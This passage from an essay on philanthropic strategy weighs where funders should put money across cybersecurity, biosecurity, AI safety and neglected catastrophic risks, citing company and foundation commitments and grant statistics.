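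Companies have put the most new money into cyber. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help protect essential services with AI tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Some of this support will be OpenAI's own products, so the sum is hard to compare with $1 billion in grants. A foundation might still spend less on cyber in response, based on the earlier calculation of how others' spending changes its own best share.

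Coefficient Giving, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation have not announced any such withdrawal. The clearest response has been to stay in a field and look for work that richer organisations leave out. The OpenAI Foundation had already decided in June to focus its cyber grants on organisations that can't afford strong defences, because large companies can pay for their own. It gave a similar reason for funding model safety, saying that AI companies already spend heavily on it but society also needs independent evaluators. Beckers's fund included cybersecurity when it launched, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement.

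There is a good reason to keep funding research on loss of control after companies have entered the field. A company can pay for research on its own models, but outsiders have less reason to trust the findings if no one else is paying. Even foundation money may not be fully independent. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. The money available to scrutinise these companies would then depend partly on their market value.

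Some funders try to limit this conflict. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it doesn't profit from policies it helps promote.

In biology, it is too early to tell whether government money will push foundations out. The UK announced its £165 million only in late October, and the new laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. BlueDot had not moved away from the field by 1 November, when all ten projects it wanted people to start with its seed grants were in biosecurity.

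### The newest risk or the neglected one

People who want funders to follow the newest risk argue that early money achieves more. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. If a risk is growing quickly, a funder that waits to see whether others will pay may find that nobody has built the team it needs. The largest funder also has less reason to wait, because there are few others who might pay.

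Those who favour neglected risks worry that everyone will follow the same news, and SFF's 2025 grants support this concern. AI received about 86% of the money, while catastrophic risks other than AI and biology received $161,000, less than half of one percent. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* suggests that the fund used to support a wider range of work, including work on nuclear war, and notes that many grantees had moved into AI in the past year or two. This is an impression, since the author hadn't studied earlier years as closely. If it is right, the neglected fields lost organisations as well as money.

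The same argument goes on within AI safety. Some donors expect future money from Anthropic's staff and investors to go mostly to technical research, so they want independent donors to fund political advocacy. Their case depends on a forecast of how other people will spend money they don't yet have, so a donor who acts on it should be ready to change course.

But neglect alone doesn't justify a grant, because a field may have little money because few people could use it well. Coefficient Giving describes a wider shortage, with more promising projects than people to work on them, and says a lack of staff is the main limit on its own growth. The biodefence expansion shows what can happen when money arrives much faster than researchers. Where a field has too few researchers, the best first grant may be one that trains people.

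Much of the disagreement disappears when funders compare specific projects instead of whole classes of harm. Cybersecurity is no longer neglected overall, but OpenAI's $1 billion will go first to operators of essential services in the United States. A hospital elsewhere with an old computer system and no security staff may still have nobody to pay for its defences. A funder could start with such hospitals and address both the newest risk and a neglected need.
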